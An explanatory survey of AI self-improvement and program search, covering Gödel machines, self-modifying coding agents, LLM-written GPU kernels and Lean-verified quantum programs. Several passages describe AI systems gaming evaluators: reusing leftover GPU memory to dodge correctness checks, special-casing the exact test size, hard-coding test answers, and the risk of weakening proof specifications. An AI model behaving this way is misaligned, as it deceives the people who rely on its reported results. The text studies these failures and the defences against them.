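A search could in principle also improve its own code. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The machine starts with a problem solver, a proof searcher and axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what it knows about its environment, and a *utility function* that measures success. The proof searcher, a version of Levin search, runs programs that write proofs.

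Before making a rewrite, a Gödel machine must prove that doing so now yields higher expected utility than continuing to search. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal because continuing to search includes the possibility of finding any other rewrite later, so the proof already accounts for the option of waiting for a better one.

For example, suppose a machine has 1,000 steps left and earns one point per step. It finds a rewrite that would let it earn two points per step, but making the rewrite takes 10 steps, during which it earns nothing. Rewriting now would give 2 × 990 = 1,980 points, compared with 1,000 for never rewriting. The machine must also compare rewriting now with waiting for a better rewrite. If it would find a three-point rewrite after 100 more steps, and that rewrite also took 10 steps, waiting would give 100 + 3 × 890 = 2,770 points. It can make the two-point rewrite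 only if it can prove that waiting is worth less, perhaps because its axioms imply that no program can earn more than two points per step.

The guarantee depends on the axioms and the utility function, just as a Lean proof depends on its statement. It also doesn't ensure that the machine will ever change. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so some improvements may have no proof, and others may have proofs too long to find in time.

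*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the optimality theorem to a self-improvement program designed for LLMs. To do so, it replaces the program's evaluator and its rule for making changes, and adds axioms and a utility function from outside.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that proving a change will improve an AI system is impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions. For example, a new testing tool may help one LLM but confuse another. Their system uses a benchmark score instead of a proof.

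The system improves a *coding agent*, a Python program that uses an LLM to edit software. The LLM stays fixed. The archive begins with one simple agent, which can run commands and edit files. At each step, the system chooses a parent, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new agent first attempts 10 programming tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code, and the most promising agents attempt 200. Every agent that still works enters the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

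After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. The run took about two weeks. The agents had learned to view and edit parts of files, to make several attempts at a task, and to have an LLM choose the best one.

On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search. The same agent scored only 30.7% on the full benchmark, a drop that selection bias would explain. But the improvements carried over to other settings. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the first agent. When the researchers replaced its LLM with a newer one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the first agent using the same LLM.

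Using scores instead of proofs makes self-modification practical, but no individual change is guaranteed to help. An agent that can solve half of all such tasks will often score anywhere from 44% to 56% on a sample of 60, so a small gain may be luck. A score also doesn't measure how a change will affect later rewrites, which the Gödel machine's proof must cover. Zhang, Hu and colleagues assume that an agent that codes better will also be better at improving itself. Progress soon slowed when they had the first agent write all the changes, which supports this assumption.

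Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, so a rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have ended the lineage that led to that agent.

### Successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption that agents that are better at coding are also better at improving themselves. They found only a weak correlation between an agent's score and the later success of its descendants, so their system judges an agent by its own results combined with those of all its descendants. Suppose each agent attempts 10 tasks. Agent A solves 6 and its two offspring solve 2 and 1, while agent B solves 4 and its two offspring solve 5 and 6. A has the higher score, but the system favours B because B's family solves 15 tasks out of 30 and A's solves only 9. The system reached 56.67% on SWE-bench Verified and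 used less than half the processor time of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

Wang and colleagues also prove that knowing exactly how well an agent's descendants will do would be enough to implement a Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, that proofs use no resources and that every rewrite uses the same amount. The real system only estimates how well descendants will do from a limited number of tests, so the Gödel machine's guarantee doesn't apply to it.

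In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure turns test results into instructions for the next change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this procedure part of the code that agents can rewrite. On new test cases, the resulting agents were 71% accurate at predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, compared with 63% for an existing system. Agents that had evolved on paper review and robot control were also better than the initial agent at producing agents for a new task, grading mathematics solutions. In 50 steps they raised the score from 0 to 0.63, while the initial agent typically made no progress.

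The evidence that such gains accumulate is weaker. After 200 steps of further self-modification on the grading task, runs that began with the experienced agents reached 0.64 and those that began from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues state that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. In their main experiments, the agents could not change how the system tested them or chose parents. The agents also could not see the final test cases, but the researchers acknowledge that agents could still exploit flaws in the training score.

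The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents share experience with one another.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that restores part of the lost guarantee. The system tests each proposed change separately from the search that produced it, and accepts the change only if the evidence is strong enough to keep the risk of any wrong acceptance over the whole run within a fixed limit. For example, it could allow a 2.5% chance of wrongly accepting the first change it tests, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous chance for each one after that. The chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement would then be at most 5%, however many changes it tested. The guarantee applies only to the chosen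 measure of performance, and stricter tests also reject more real improvements.

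## GPU kernels: programs accepted because they pass tests

A GPU kernel is a low-level program that carries out one computation on a graphics processor (GPU), such as multiplying two matrices. Training and running AI models consist largely of such computations, so faster kernels save a lot of money. Searches that use LLMs to find faster kernels usually accept any program that passes a few tests. Passing a finite set of tests does prove some sorting programs correct, but the argument behind that proof fails for programs that do arithmetic on their inputs, as most GPU kernels do.

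### The usual evaluator

The LLM starts with working code in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, and has to replace it with a kernel that gives the same results in less time. The kernel is usually written in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs. KernelBench, the most widely used collection of such tasks, has 250: 100 single operations, 100 short chains of operations and 50 complete neural networks.

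Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, describe the usual evaluator. In outline:

```
x = random numbers between 0 and 1
expected = reference(x)                 # the PyTorch code
output = kernel(x)
if any |output - expected| > tol + tol * |expected|:
    reject
speedup = time(reference) / time(kernel)
```

The tolerance, `tol`, is necessary because GPUs add numbers in varying orders, and rounding makes the results differ. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101.

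A test with a fixed tolerance accepts a kernel that outputs only zeros when the correct answers are all smaller than the tolerance. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, so a long list gives tiny outputs. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) notes that the largest correct output in KernelBench's softmax problem is about 0.000004, while the tolerance is 0.0001.

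### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI released the AI CUDA Engineer, which used LLMs and evolutionary search to write kernels for all 250 KernelBench problems. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported a median speedup of 1.34× over all the problems and speedups of at least 50× for a few operations. They also published more than 17,000 "verified" kernels, meaning kernels that had passed the tests. In its announcement, the company emphasised the extreme cases and claimed speedups of 10 to 100× for common operations.

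Outsiders soon found that some of the kernels were bogus. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that a Twitter user had found the system exploiting a memory flaw in the evaluator to avoid the correctness check. By 24 February, Sakana had confirmed the flaw and apologised. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) quotes the company's statement that the system could also find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks.

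According to Halfacree, Sakana had already thrown out some early results because the system had reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run. This is possible because GPU memory usually keeps its contents after a program releases it. If an evaluator computes the correct answer and then releases the memory holding it, a kernel that requests an output array of the same size and writes nothing to it may receive the old answer. The kernel will then appear to be both correct and extremely fast.

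Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, later told Nikkei Asia that preliminary results pointed to gains of 10% to 100% (a speedup of 1.1× to 2×), according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

The company's researchers then built a stricter benchmark, which tests each kernel on several input sizes and starting states. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) also ran a new version of their system on 200 of the old KernelBench tasks. The average speedup was 3.13× on all 200 tasks and 1.49× when they excluded tasks with exploitable flaws, some of which had produced fake speedups of 50× to 120×. The second average covers fewer tasks, so it is not a corrected score for all 200.

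Some of KernelBench's flaws are in the tasks themselves. One problem takes the largest number in each row of a matrix and subtracts the average of that single number, which is the number itself. The result is always zero, and the last operation leaves zero unchanged. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found three problems whose answer is always zero. GPT-5.5 detected this in all three and wrote kernels that return zeros, with speedups of up to 235×. These kernels are correct, so neither testing nor proof can rule them out, and the only remedy is to remove the tasks.

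### A shortcut for positive numbers

Zhang, Yu and colleagues removed the three tasks, tested kernels on a wider range of inputs, and compared their speed with a more realistic PyTorch baseline. Together, these changes reduced GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.43× to 0.88×, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. No other model they tested did better.

The need for a wider range of inputs is clearest for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others unchanged. KernelBench tests it on a matrix of random numbers between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5's program did the following:

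```
if x has 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns:
    return x
else:
    return real_relu(x)
```

The size in the first line is the size of the test matrix. Since that matrix contains no negative numbers, the program could return it unchanged and still be correct, which gave a speedup of 374×. Tests on matrices of other sizes would not have exposed the exploit, because the program runs a real ReLU kernel on those.

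More tests of the same kind would not have helped either, because this program is correct on every input from the distribution tested. The bounds from random tests in the FunSearch section apply only to inputs from that distribution. To catch the error, the evaluator has to test negative numbers in a matrix of exactly the size that triggers the shortcut.

The new evaluator therefore keeps the sizes fixed and changes the values:

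| Test inputs | Errors they are meant to expose |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | ordinary mistakes |
| Multiplied by 3 | overflow and rounding errors with larger numbers |
| Multiplied by 0.01 | errors near zero |
| Multiplied by −1 | shortcuts that assume positive inputs |

A kernel must pass all four tests. The negative inputs caught the most failures, including the ReLU exploit.

The tests also catch honest mistakes. Some operations need the variance of a list, which can be computed as the average of the squares minus the square of the average. Rounded to four significant digits, the squares of 100 and 101 are 10,000 and 10,200, and their average is 10,100. The square of the average, 100.5, also rounds to 10,100, so the formula gives a variance of 0 instead of 0.25. A kernel written by GPT-5.5 that used this formula had errors below 0.0001 on the usual inputs, but an error of 0.236 when the inputs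 were three times as large.

### A baseline with a feature switched off

The other change concerns only speed. Recent Nvidia GPUs have units called tensor cores that multiply small blocks of matrices very quickly. PyTorch can use them for ordinary 32-bit numbers in a mode called TF32, which keeps fewer digits. Users can turn this mode on with one line of code, but KernelBench measured PyTorch with it off.

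Suppose a matrix multiplication takes PyTorch 8 milliseconds with TF32 off and 4 milliseconds with it on. A kernel that uses the tensor cores and takes 5 milliseconds has a speedup of 8/5 = 1.6× over PyTorch with TF32 off, but 4/5 = 0.8× over PyTorch with TF32 on. The kernel is correct in both comparisons, but using it in place of PyTorch with TF32 on would make the multiplication slower.

The two changes affected different problems. The table below counts the problems on which at least one of the seven models lost a result. A model lost a result under the changed baseline if its speedup fell by half or more, and under the new tests if its kernel had passed the usual test but failed a new one.

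| Type of problem | Total | Baseline only | Tests only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 100 | 16 | 26 | 0 |
| Chains of operations | 100 | 32 | 2 | 5 |
| Complete networks | 50 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

For chains of operations, the new baseline caused nearly all of the fall in GPT-5.5's average score, reducing it from 1.67× to 0.88×. The new tests then reduced it to 0.85×. These chains often include matrix multiplications, which TF32 speeds up. For single operations, the new tests reduced the average from 1.37× to 1.17×, and the new baseline then reduced it to 0.90×. Many single operations, such as ReLU, don't multiply matrices and are easy to fake.

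These averages are geometric means, in which speedups of 2× and 0.5× cancel out. This limits the influence of extreme results but does not remove it. If 99 problems have a speedup of 1× and one has a fake speedup of 374×, the geometric mean is 374^(1/100), or about 1.06×.

The result also depends on the number format. With 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses tensor cores by default, GPT-5.5 averaged a 1.63× speedup on chains of operations, even with the new tests. Its kernels often combined several steps into one, which saves the time spent writing intermediate results to memory and reading them back. This saving matters more when the matrix multiplication is faster.

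### Newer models and agents

The 0.88× figure comes from tests that Zhang, Yu and colleagues ran in May 2026, so it is already old for this field. Each model wrote five kernels per problem without seeing any test results, and the fastest correct one counted. A generate-and-evaluate loop would have let the models measure their kernels and revise them.

*JustGoal* (October 2026) reports that an AI system given only a goal produces kernels that beat those written by experts. It also describes AVO, an Nvidia system whose kernels for attention (a central operation in language models) outperformed expert versions in some of the configurations tested. Expert kernels are a more demanding baseline than default PyTorch. The newer systems commonly also include an independent check, partly because optimisation can exploit flaws in an evaluator.

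### Gains that disappear in use

Even a correct kernel with an accurately measured speedup may not make a larger program faster. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, presented at ICLR 2026, measured how often this happens when an LLM improves code over many steps. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) reprint the study with its details in *SpecBench*.

The researchers gave three LLMs 43 kernel tasks from KernelBench, with 100 steps per run. During the search, the LLM saw only how fast its kernel ran in isolation. Afterwards, the researchers inserted the kernel into a program that trains a complete neural network and measured the training speed. They also tested the LLMs on ten problems from ALE-Bench, a collection of scheduling, packing and other optimisation problems. For these, the LLM saw scores on a few test cases during the search, and the final score was based on the full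 set.

In 73.8% of the KernelBench runs and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench runs, the visible score improved but the real one did not. On KernelBench, the gap between the share of tasks with a visible gain and the share with a real gain grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. Most of the real improvements seem to come from early steps, while later steps increasingly produce changes that improve only the visible score.

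Not all of the cases that the study calls "reward hacking" are cheating. Some kernels did break training, for example by disabling calculations that a network needs in order to learn. But if an operation takes 2% of the training time, a good kernel that doubles its speed saves only 1%, which small measurement errors or extra data copying can cancel out. The 73.8% therefore measures how often the visible score was misleading, and the share of kernels that actually exploited the evaluator is probably lower.

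Asking the LLM to review its own work gave mixed results. On KernelBench, the rate of misleading gains was 78.5% without reviews, and 59.1% when the LLM looked for signs of cheating after every new best score. On ALE-Bench, the same procedure raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%. Reviews at random steps helped on KernelBench when they followed 15% of steps, but not 10% or 20%. This irregular pattern is weak evidence that the reviews themselves made the difference.

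Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap on 30 larger programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating system. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, which covered one feature at a time, but did worse on hidden tests that combined features. One agent's 2,900-line "compiler" was a table of memorised test inputs. Among the worst runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size.

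### An evaluator that is right 99% of the time

Suppose 1% of the candidates in a search are correct, and the evaluator accepts all of these but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, it accepts all 100 correct ones and 99 of the 9,900 wrong ones. The evaluator classifies 99% of the candidates correctly, but about half of the 199 it accepts are wrong.

Generating more candidates does not help. Among 100,000 candidates, the evaluator accepts 1,000 correct ones and 990 wrong ones, so the proportion stays the same. If q is the share of candidates that are correct and f is the share of wrong ones that pass, the share of accepted candidates that are wrong is

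f(1 − q) / (q + f(1 − q)).

The number of candidates does not appear in this formula.

When a search returns the fastest accepted kernel, generating more candidates can make it more likely to return a wrong one, because wrong kernels are often fast as a result of skipping necessary work. If every wrong kernel that passes the tests is faster than every correct one, the search returns a wrong kernel whenever at least one passes, which is almost certain within 1,000 candidates.

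If a better generator got half of its candidates right, only about 1% of the accepted ones would be wrong. A second check would have about the same effect if it caught 99% of the wrong kernels that the first check missed. But repeating the ReLU test a thousand times with new positive numbers would still accept the program that returns its input.

### Hidden and varied tests

Hidden tests prevent a program from being written to fit known test cases, but they have to cover the right kinds of input. Zhang, Yu and colleagues use four sets of inputs that are all multiples of the same random numbers, which leaves some errors undetected.

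In one problem, each entry of a table is a prediction, and each column has a target of 1 or −1. The program must compute 1 minus the prediction times the target for every entry, replace negative results with zero, and average everything. A kernel written by the model Kimi K2.6 applied the targets to rows instead of columns. If both rows of a small table contain the predictions 1 and 0, and the targets are 1 and −1, the correct average is 0.5, but the kernel's method gives 1. The test table has about a billion random entries, and both methods use each target equally often, so on the usual inputs the two averages typically differ by about 0.00001, far below the tolerance of 0.001. The kernel passed all four tests with a speedup of 8.3×.

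Hidden tests, like fresh tests, lose their value once their results influence the search. Zhang, Yu and colleagues warn that a model could adjust a kernel to pass on the inputs it failed without fixing the underlying error.

Hidden scores can also help select better generators. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had an AI system rewrite the code of a research agent, and kept a rewrite only if the new agent did better on data it could not see. They then tested the agents on kernel tasks, which played no part in the selection. The rate at which gains disappeared in real training fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% for the last. Each rate covers only 38 combinations of a kernel and a training program, so the difference is about nine cases. The researchers don't know which rewrites caused the change.

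### LLM reviewers

An LLM can look for errors and exploits by reading the code instead of running it. Lange, Sun and colleagues built three LLM reviewers to predict compilation, memory and numerical errors. After tuning on sets of 30 kernels, the reviewers were right 82%, 80% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These accuracies are far too low for a final check, but the researchers used the reviewers only to decide which kernels to put through slower tests on a GPU.

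Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 to judge 453 kernels that had passed all four tests and beaten the realistic baseline. Both models objected to six kernels, including the one that confused rows and columns. A manual review concluded that four of the six were exploits and two were legitimate optimisations for a particular size. Another 42 kernels drew an objection from only one model. Eight of these, flagged only by Claude, used incorrect algebra whose errors happened to stay within the tolerance. Rejecting a kernel only when both models object would therefore let wrong kernels through.

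One of the four supposed exploits also looks defensible. The task is to compute running products along each row, so the row 2, 3, 4 gives 2, 6, 24. GPT-5.5's kernel fills the output with zeros in advance and stops as soon as a product becomes zero. If no product becomes zero, the kernel continues to the end of the row, so Claude was mistaken when it objected that such rows would get wrong answers. Zero times any finite number is zero, so the shortcut is correct for all finite inputs. It fails only if a later entry is infinite or NaN ("not a number"), as GPT-5.5 pointed out in its own review.

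*EvilGenie* (2025) reports that LLM reviewers did better on ordinary programming problems, in an environment that made cheating easy. They were highly effective at detecting cheating in clear cases, and adding hidden tests helped little. A program with the expected answers written into it is easier to recognise than many kernel errors, which involve one wrong index or an invalid simplification.

### Recorded failures

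When a kernel fails a test, the evaluator can save a *failure certificate*, which contains the input, the correct output and the kernel's output. For the ReLU exploit, the input could be a matrix of the critical size filled with −1. The correct output is all zeros, but the kernel returns −1 everywhere. Anyone can rerun the kernel on the saved input to confirm that the rejection was justified.

The evaluator can also be improved by saving the inputs that caused such failures and running every new kernel on them. This resembles the counterexample method for sorting programs, except that here no solver is guaranteed to find an error if one exists. *JustGoal* reports that a system called AdaExplore also turns repeated failures into general rules about which kernels are valid. Passing all of these checks does not prove a kernel correct, however many there are.

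### Proofs that two programs are equivalent

*LARK* (Zhang, Nie et al., 2026) replaces the correctness tests with a proof in Lean. People first define how a GPU behaves and what each instruction does, once for each programming language. LLM agents then try to prove that each kernel computes the same function as the PyTorch code on all permitted inputs, and Lean checks the proof. No proof exists for the ReLU exploit unless the specification permits only positive inputs.

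The method also covers errors that depend on timing. A GPU runs thousands of threads (parallel sequences of instructions), and the programmer has to add barriers where some threads must wait for others. In one example, a missing barrier lets one thread overwrite data that another is still reading. The kernel can pass every test if the threads happen to run in a harmless order on the test GPU. LARK requires a proof that no such conflict, or *data race*, can occur. Here, the proof attempt fails and identifies two threads that use the same memory cell.

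To test LARK, the researchers made 42 broken kernels, each by changing one detail in a verified kernel, such as a loop limit or a barrier. LARK rejected all of them. It also verified nine of ten kernels adapted from widely used software and found a data race in the tenth. That race is harmless because the program discards the affected value, but LARK rejects every kernel with a race, so a kernel it rejects may still give correct results.

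The proofs take a lot of compute. Claude Opus 5.5 verified all five kernels that combined several operations, but needed an average of 107 million input tokens for each. The smaller model GLM 5.3 succeeded on 9 or 10 of 12 single operations, depending on the programming language. With proofs this compute-intensive, a search would have to score most candidates with tests and prove only the winner correct.

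Zhang, Nie and colleagues prove equivalence in exact arithmetic and leave rounding to tests. The two ways of computing a variance give the same result in exact arithmetic, so such a proof could accept the GPT-5.5 kernel whose results were off by 0.236. LARK also does not guarantee that a kernel stays within the memory reserved for it. For nine of the ten kernels from existing software, the researchers had to change the code's meaning slightly, for example by treating a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one. Any proof for these kernels covers only the changed version.

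## Quantum programs in Lean: a proof required for every accepted solution

*Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind search in which LLM agents write programs for quantum computers. Unlike the usual search for GPU kernels, this one accepts no solution without proof. Each program must come with two Lean proofs, one that it is correct and one that sets an upper limit on the resources it needs to run. The researchers had little choice but to require proofs, because nobody can run most of these programs yet.

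### Why tests are not enough

A *qubit* is the quantum version of a bit. While n ordinary bits hold one of 2^n possible strings, n qubits can hold a *superposition* of all of them, in which each string has a complex number called its *amplitude*. A computer that simulates the qubits may therefore have to store 2^n numbers. This takes about 17 gigabytes for 30 qubits and about 18 million gigabytes for 50. The agents' programs for problems in physics and chemistry use between 333 and 6,033 qubits.

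Real quantum computers can't run the programs either. Shirobokov and colleagues expect early error-corrected machines to run about a million operations, and one of the programs needs about 100 billion of the most resource-intensive kind. Researchers could test a scaled-down version, but a program that works on 10 qubits may still fail on 4,000.

Simple tests also miss some quantum errors. Suppose a program should leave a qubit unchanged but instead reverses the sign of the amplitude of 1. The probability of measuring a value is the squared size of its amplitude, so a qubit that starts as 0 or 1 still gives the right result every time. But if the qubit starts with equal amplitudes for 0 and 1, the error makes them opposite. The Hadamard gate, a common next step, then produces a definite 1 instead of a definite 0.

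Some programs are still easy to simulate. If every gate turns each bit string into a single bit string, possibly flipping its sign, a simulator that starts from one string only has to track the current string and its sign. One of the five problems in the study has good solutions of this type.

### A specification with blanks

The usual way to state what a program must do is a *Hoare triple*, which consists of a precondition, a program and a postcondition. It means that if the precondition holds at the start, the program finishes and the postcondition holds at the end.

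The following program exchanges two bit strings, x and y, without extra storage. The string x ⊕ y has a 0 in each position where x and y agree and a 1 where they differ, so applying ⊕ y twice to a string leaves it unchanged.

```
{ x = a and y = b }       # precondition
x := x ⊕ y
y := x ⊕ y
x := x ⊕ y
{ x = b and y = a }       # postcondition
```

To prove this triple, start from the postcondition and work out what must hold before each line:

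| Point in the program | What must hold there |
|---|---|
| After line 3 | x = b and y = a |
| Before line 3 | x ⊕ y = b and y = a |
| Before line 2 | y = b and x ⊕ y = a |
| Before line 1 | y = b and x = a |

The last row is the precondition, so the program is correct for strings of every length. Two 64-bit strings have 2^128 possible combinations, far too many to test.

In a specification for a search, people write the conditions and decide how to count the cost. They put `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for something missing, wherever the agents have to supply a program, a number or a proof. For the exchange, it would look roughly like this:

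```
-- written by people
def Exchanges P := for all a and b,
                   {x = a and y = b} P {x = b and y = a}
def cost P      := the number of ⊕ operations in P

-- left for the agents
def program      := sorry
def claimed_cost := sorry
theorem correct : Exchanges program            := sorry
theorem cheap   : cost program ≤ claimed_cost  := sorry
```

An agent could fill in the three lines above, the number 3 and the two proofs.

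The same program also works on qubits, where a *CNOT* gate carries out each ⊕. *Lean-QuantumAlg* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) uses it to show why both theorems must be about the same program. An AI agent might prove that a circuit exchanges two qubits, then claim to prove that it uses three gates by proving only that 3 = 1 + 1 + 1. Lean would accept both proofs, but the second would be just as valid if the circuit had 300 gates. In the outline above, `cheap` refers to `program`, so this trick wouldn't work. The paper also warns about counts that treat a resource-intensive subroutine as a single gate, or that leave out the repeated runs an algorithm needs.

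A quantum state can meet a condition to a degree between 0 and 1. If measuring a qubit would give 1 with probability 0.7, the qubit meets the condition "this qubit is 1" to degree 0.7. A quantum Hoare triple means that the final state meets the postcondition at least to the degree that the initial state met the precondition. Shirobokov and colleagues wrote a Lean library for such triples. The library also covers programs that measure some qubits partway through and use the results to decide what to do next.

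### What people fixed in the fusion problem

One of the five specifications concerns nuclear fusion. Hydrogen fuel ignites only if the alpha particles (helium nuclei) from the reaction pass enough of their energy back to the fuel. The fuel's *stopping power* is the rate at which it absorbs this energy, and a quantum computer could estimate this rate by simulating how the particles move.

The researchers fixed these parts of the problem:

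- **The particles.** An alpha particle and 218 electrons move among 216 protons that stay still.
- **The physics.** A matrix H, the *Hamiltonian*, describes the energy of the system. It determines the exact change over a time t, which is e^(−iHt).
- **The storage.** Each electron takes 18 qubits and the alpha particle takes 24, for a total of 3,948.
- **The permitted states.** Exchanging two electrons with the same spin must reverse the sign of the amplitude, as it does for real electrons.
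- **The accuracy.** The program's final state must be within 0.01 of the exact one.
- **The cost.** This is the number of qubits multiplied by the number of *T gates*, a type of gate that is expensive on error-corrected quantum computers.

The agents had to supply the circuit, its cost, the number of extra qubits it uses for intermediate results, and the two proofs. The extra qubits start at 0 and must return to 0, because leftover data in them can disturb the rest of the calculation. The correctness theorem covers every permitted starting state and every arrangement of the protons, and there are infinitely many of both.

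### Comparing each submission with the frozen specification

Lean accepts a valid proof of any statement, including a useless one. An agent that can edit the Lean files could therefore weaken a theorem, change a definition or add an *axiom*, which is an assumption that Lean accepts without proof. For example, if an agent changed the definition of `cost` so that it was zero for every program, `cheap` would be easy to prove. The line that states the theorem would stay the same, so checking only that line would not reveal the change.

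Shirobokov and colleagues prevent this with a checker that the agents cannot alter. It replays every submission in a clean environment and compares it with a frozen copy of the specification. The checker accepts a submission only if the theorems and every definition they depend on are unchanged. The proofs must have no blanks and use only Lean's three standard axioms, and the proved cost must match the claimed one.

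This comparison does not catch loopholes in the frozen specification itself. Some candidates exploited how a specification counted Toffoli gates, a type of three-qubit gate, to lower the count without improving the circuit. People and agents had to find such loopholes and revise the specification.

The researchers avoided a worse loophole in a problem about the energy levels of an enzyme. If the specification had covered only the lowest level, a circuit with no gates could have passed by always giving one number chosen to be close to it. They required the same circuit to estimate every level within 0.1 hartree (a unit of energy) of the lowest, with a typical error of at most 0.001 hartree, and no single number is that close to all of them.

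The checker also filters the solutions that agents share. Independent teams of agents share a wiki that holds the best verified solution to each problem, and new teams can start from it. Every shared solution has valid proofs, so teams can build on each other's programs without reviewing them.

An incomplete proof earns no credit, however. The teams used rough numerical estimates to decide what to try, and every four hours they discussed unproved ideas in an online forum. In a photochemistry problem, the largest single saving, 34%, came from an idea that one team proposed in the forum and another refined and proved.

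### Arcsine: fast tests first, then proofs

The arcsine of y is the angle whose sine is y, and many quantum algorithms have to compute it for a superposition of inputs. The specification used 25-bit numbers and allowed an error of at most 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ on each of the 16,777,217 possible inputs from −1 to 1.

For this problem, the agents could start with *kickmix*, a restricted set of gates that map each bit string to a single bit string with a sign. A simulator can *fuzz test* such a circuit in seconds by running it on a sample of inputs. The input and output registers together have 2^50, or about 10^15, possible starting values, so a few seconds of testing covers only a tiny fraction of them. The simulator can't handle circuits with other gates.

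The agents then moved to Lean, at first with circuits that kickmix could still express:

| Source of the circuit | Qubits | T gates | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published baseline (2018) | at least 245 | at least 440,576 | over 108 million |
| Search with fast tests | 102 | 4,884 | 498,168 |
| Search with proofs, restricted gates | 100 | 4,152 | 415,200 |
| Search with proofs, wider set of gates | 100 | 3,698 | 369,800 |

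The paper's main text credits the kickmix search with the whole reduction to 415,200, but its appendix shows that the last part came after the move to Lean. Fast tests still led to most of the improvement, reducing the figure by a factor of more than 200. The search with proofs reduced it by a further factor of 1.35.

The final circuit divides the inputs into 440 intervals and looks up the coefficients of a simple formula for each one. To compute some bits of these coefficients, it puts a qubit into an equal superposition of 0 and 1, changes the phases of the two parts and lets them interfere. This change saved 454 T gates, but the fast simulator cannot simulate the circuit because one string temporarily becomes two, which kickmix doesn't allow.

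The total saving, about 290 times, also depends on the baseline. The comparison partly favours the old circuit, because its error of about 10⁻⁶ is larger than the new specification allows and its quoted resource count leaves out some of its parts. But Shirobokov and colleagues note that a recent method for one of the old circuit's steps could reduce the resources it needs by up to a factor of three, which would lower the saving to a little under 100 times.

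### The fusion program

The published baseline for the fusion problem uses 5,650 qubits and 959 billion T gates per run. The agents found a program that uses 4,338 qubits and about 106 billion T gates, which reduces the product of the two counts by a factor of 11.8.

Both programs repeat a basic step millions of times or close to it. The number of repetitions depends on an upper limit on the strength of the forces between particles. In the baseline, this limit must cover every state the qubits can represent, even one with all 218 electrons in the same place.

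Two real electrons with the same spin cannot be at the same point. Exchanging them would leave the state unchanged, but it must also reverse the sign of the amplitude. Only zero equals its own negative, so the amplitude must be zero. Each point can therefore hold at most two electrons, one of each spin.

The agents' program uses this fact for the strong forces at short distances. Apart from a constant, the correct effect of n electrons at a point is proportional to 1 − n. The program applies cos(πn/2) instead:

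| Electrons at the point, n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − n | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| cos(πn/2) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The two rows agree whenever n is at most 2. The cosine stays between −1 and 1, so impossible states no longer raise the limit. The program would calculate the wrong force if three electrons were at one point, but the Lean proof includes the argument that this never happens in a permitted state.

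The fusion specification explicitly defines which states a program must handle, so this program doesn't exploit a gap in the evaluator as GPT-5.5's fake ReLU kernel did. To match the baseline in the photochemistry problem, the researchers required correct results for all states, including impossible ones, so the agents couldn't use this shortcut there.

The new program needs 12.8 times fewer steps than the baseline, although each step uses 1.42 times as many T gates. The saving was smaller on two problems from chemistry:

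| Problem | Baseline cost | New cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping power of fusion fuel | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8× |
| Response of a molecule to light | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.2× |
| Energy levels of an enzyme that breaks down drugs | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.5× |

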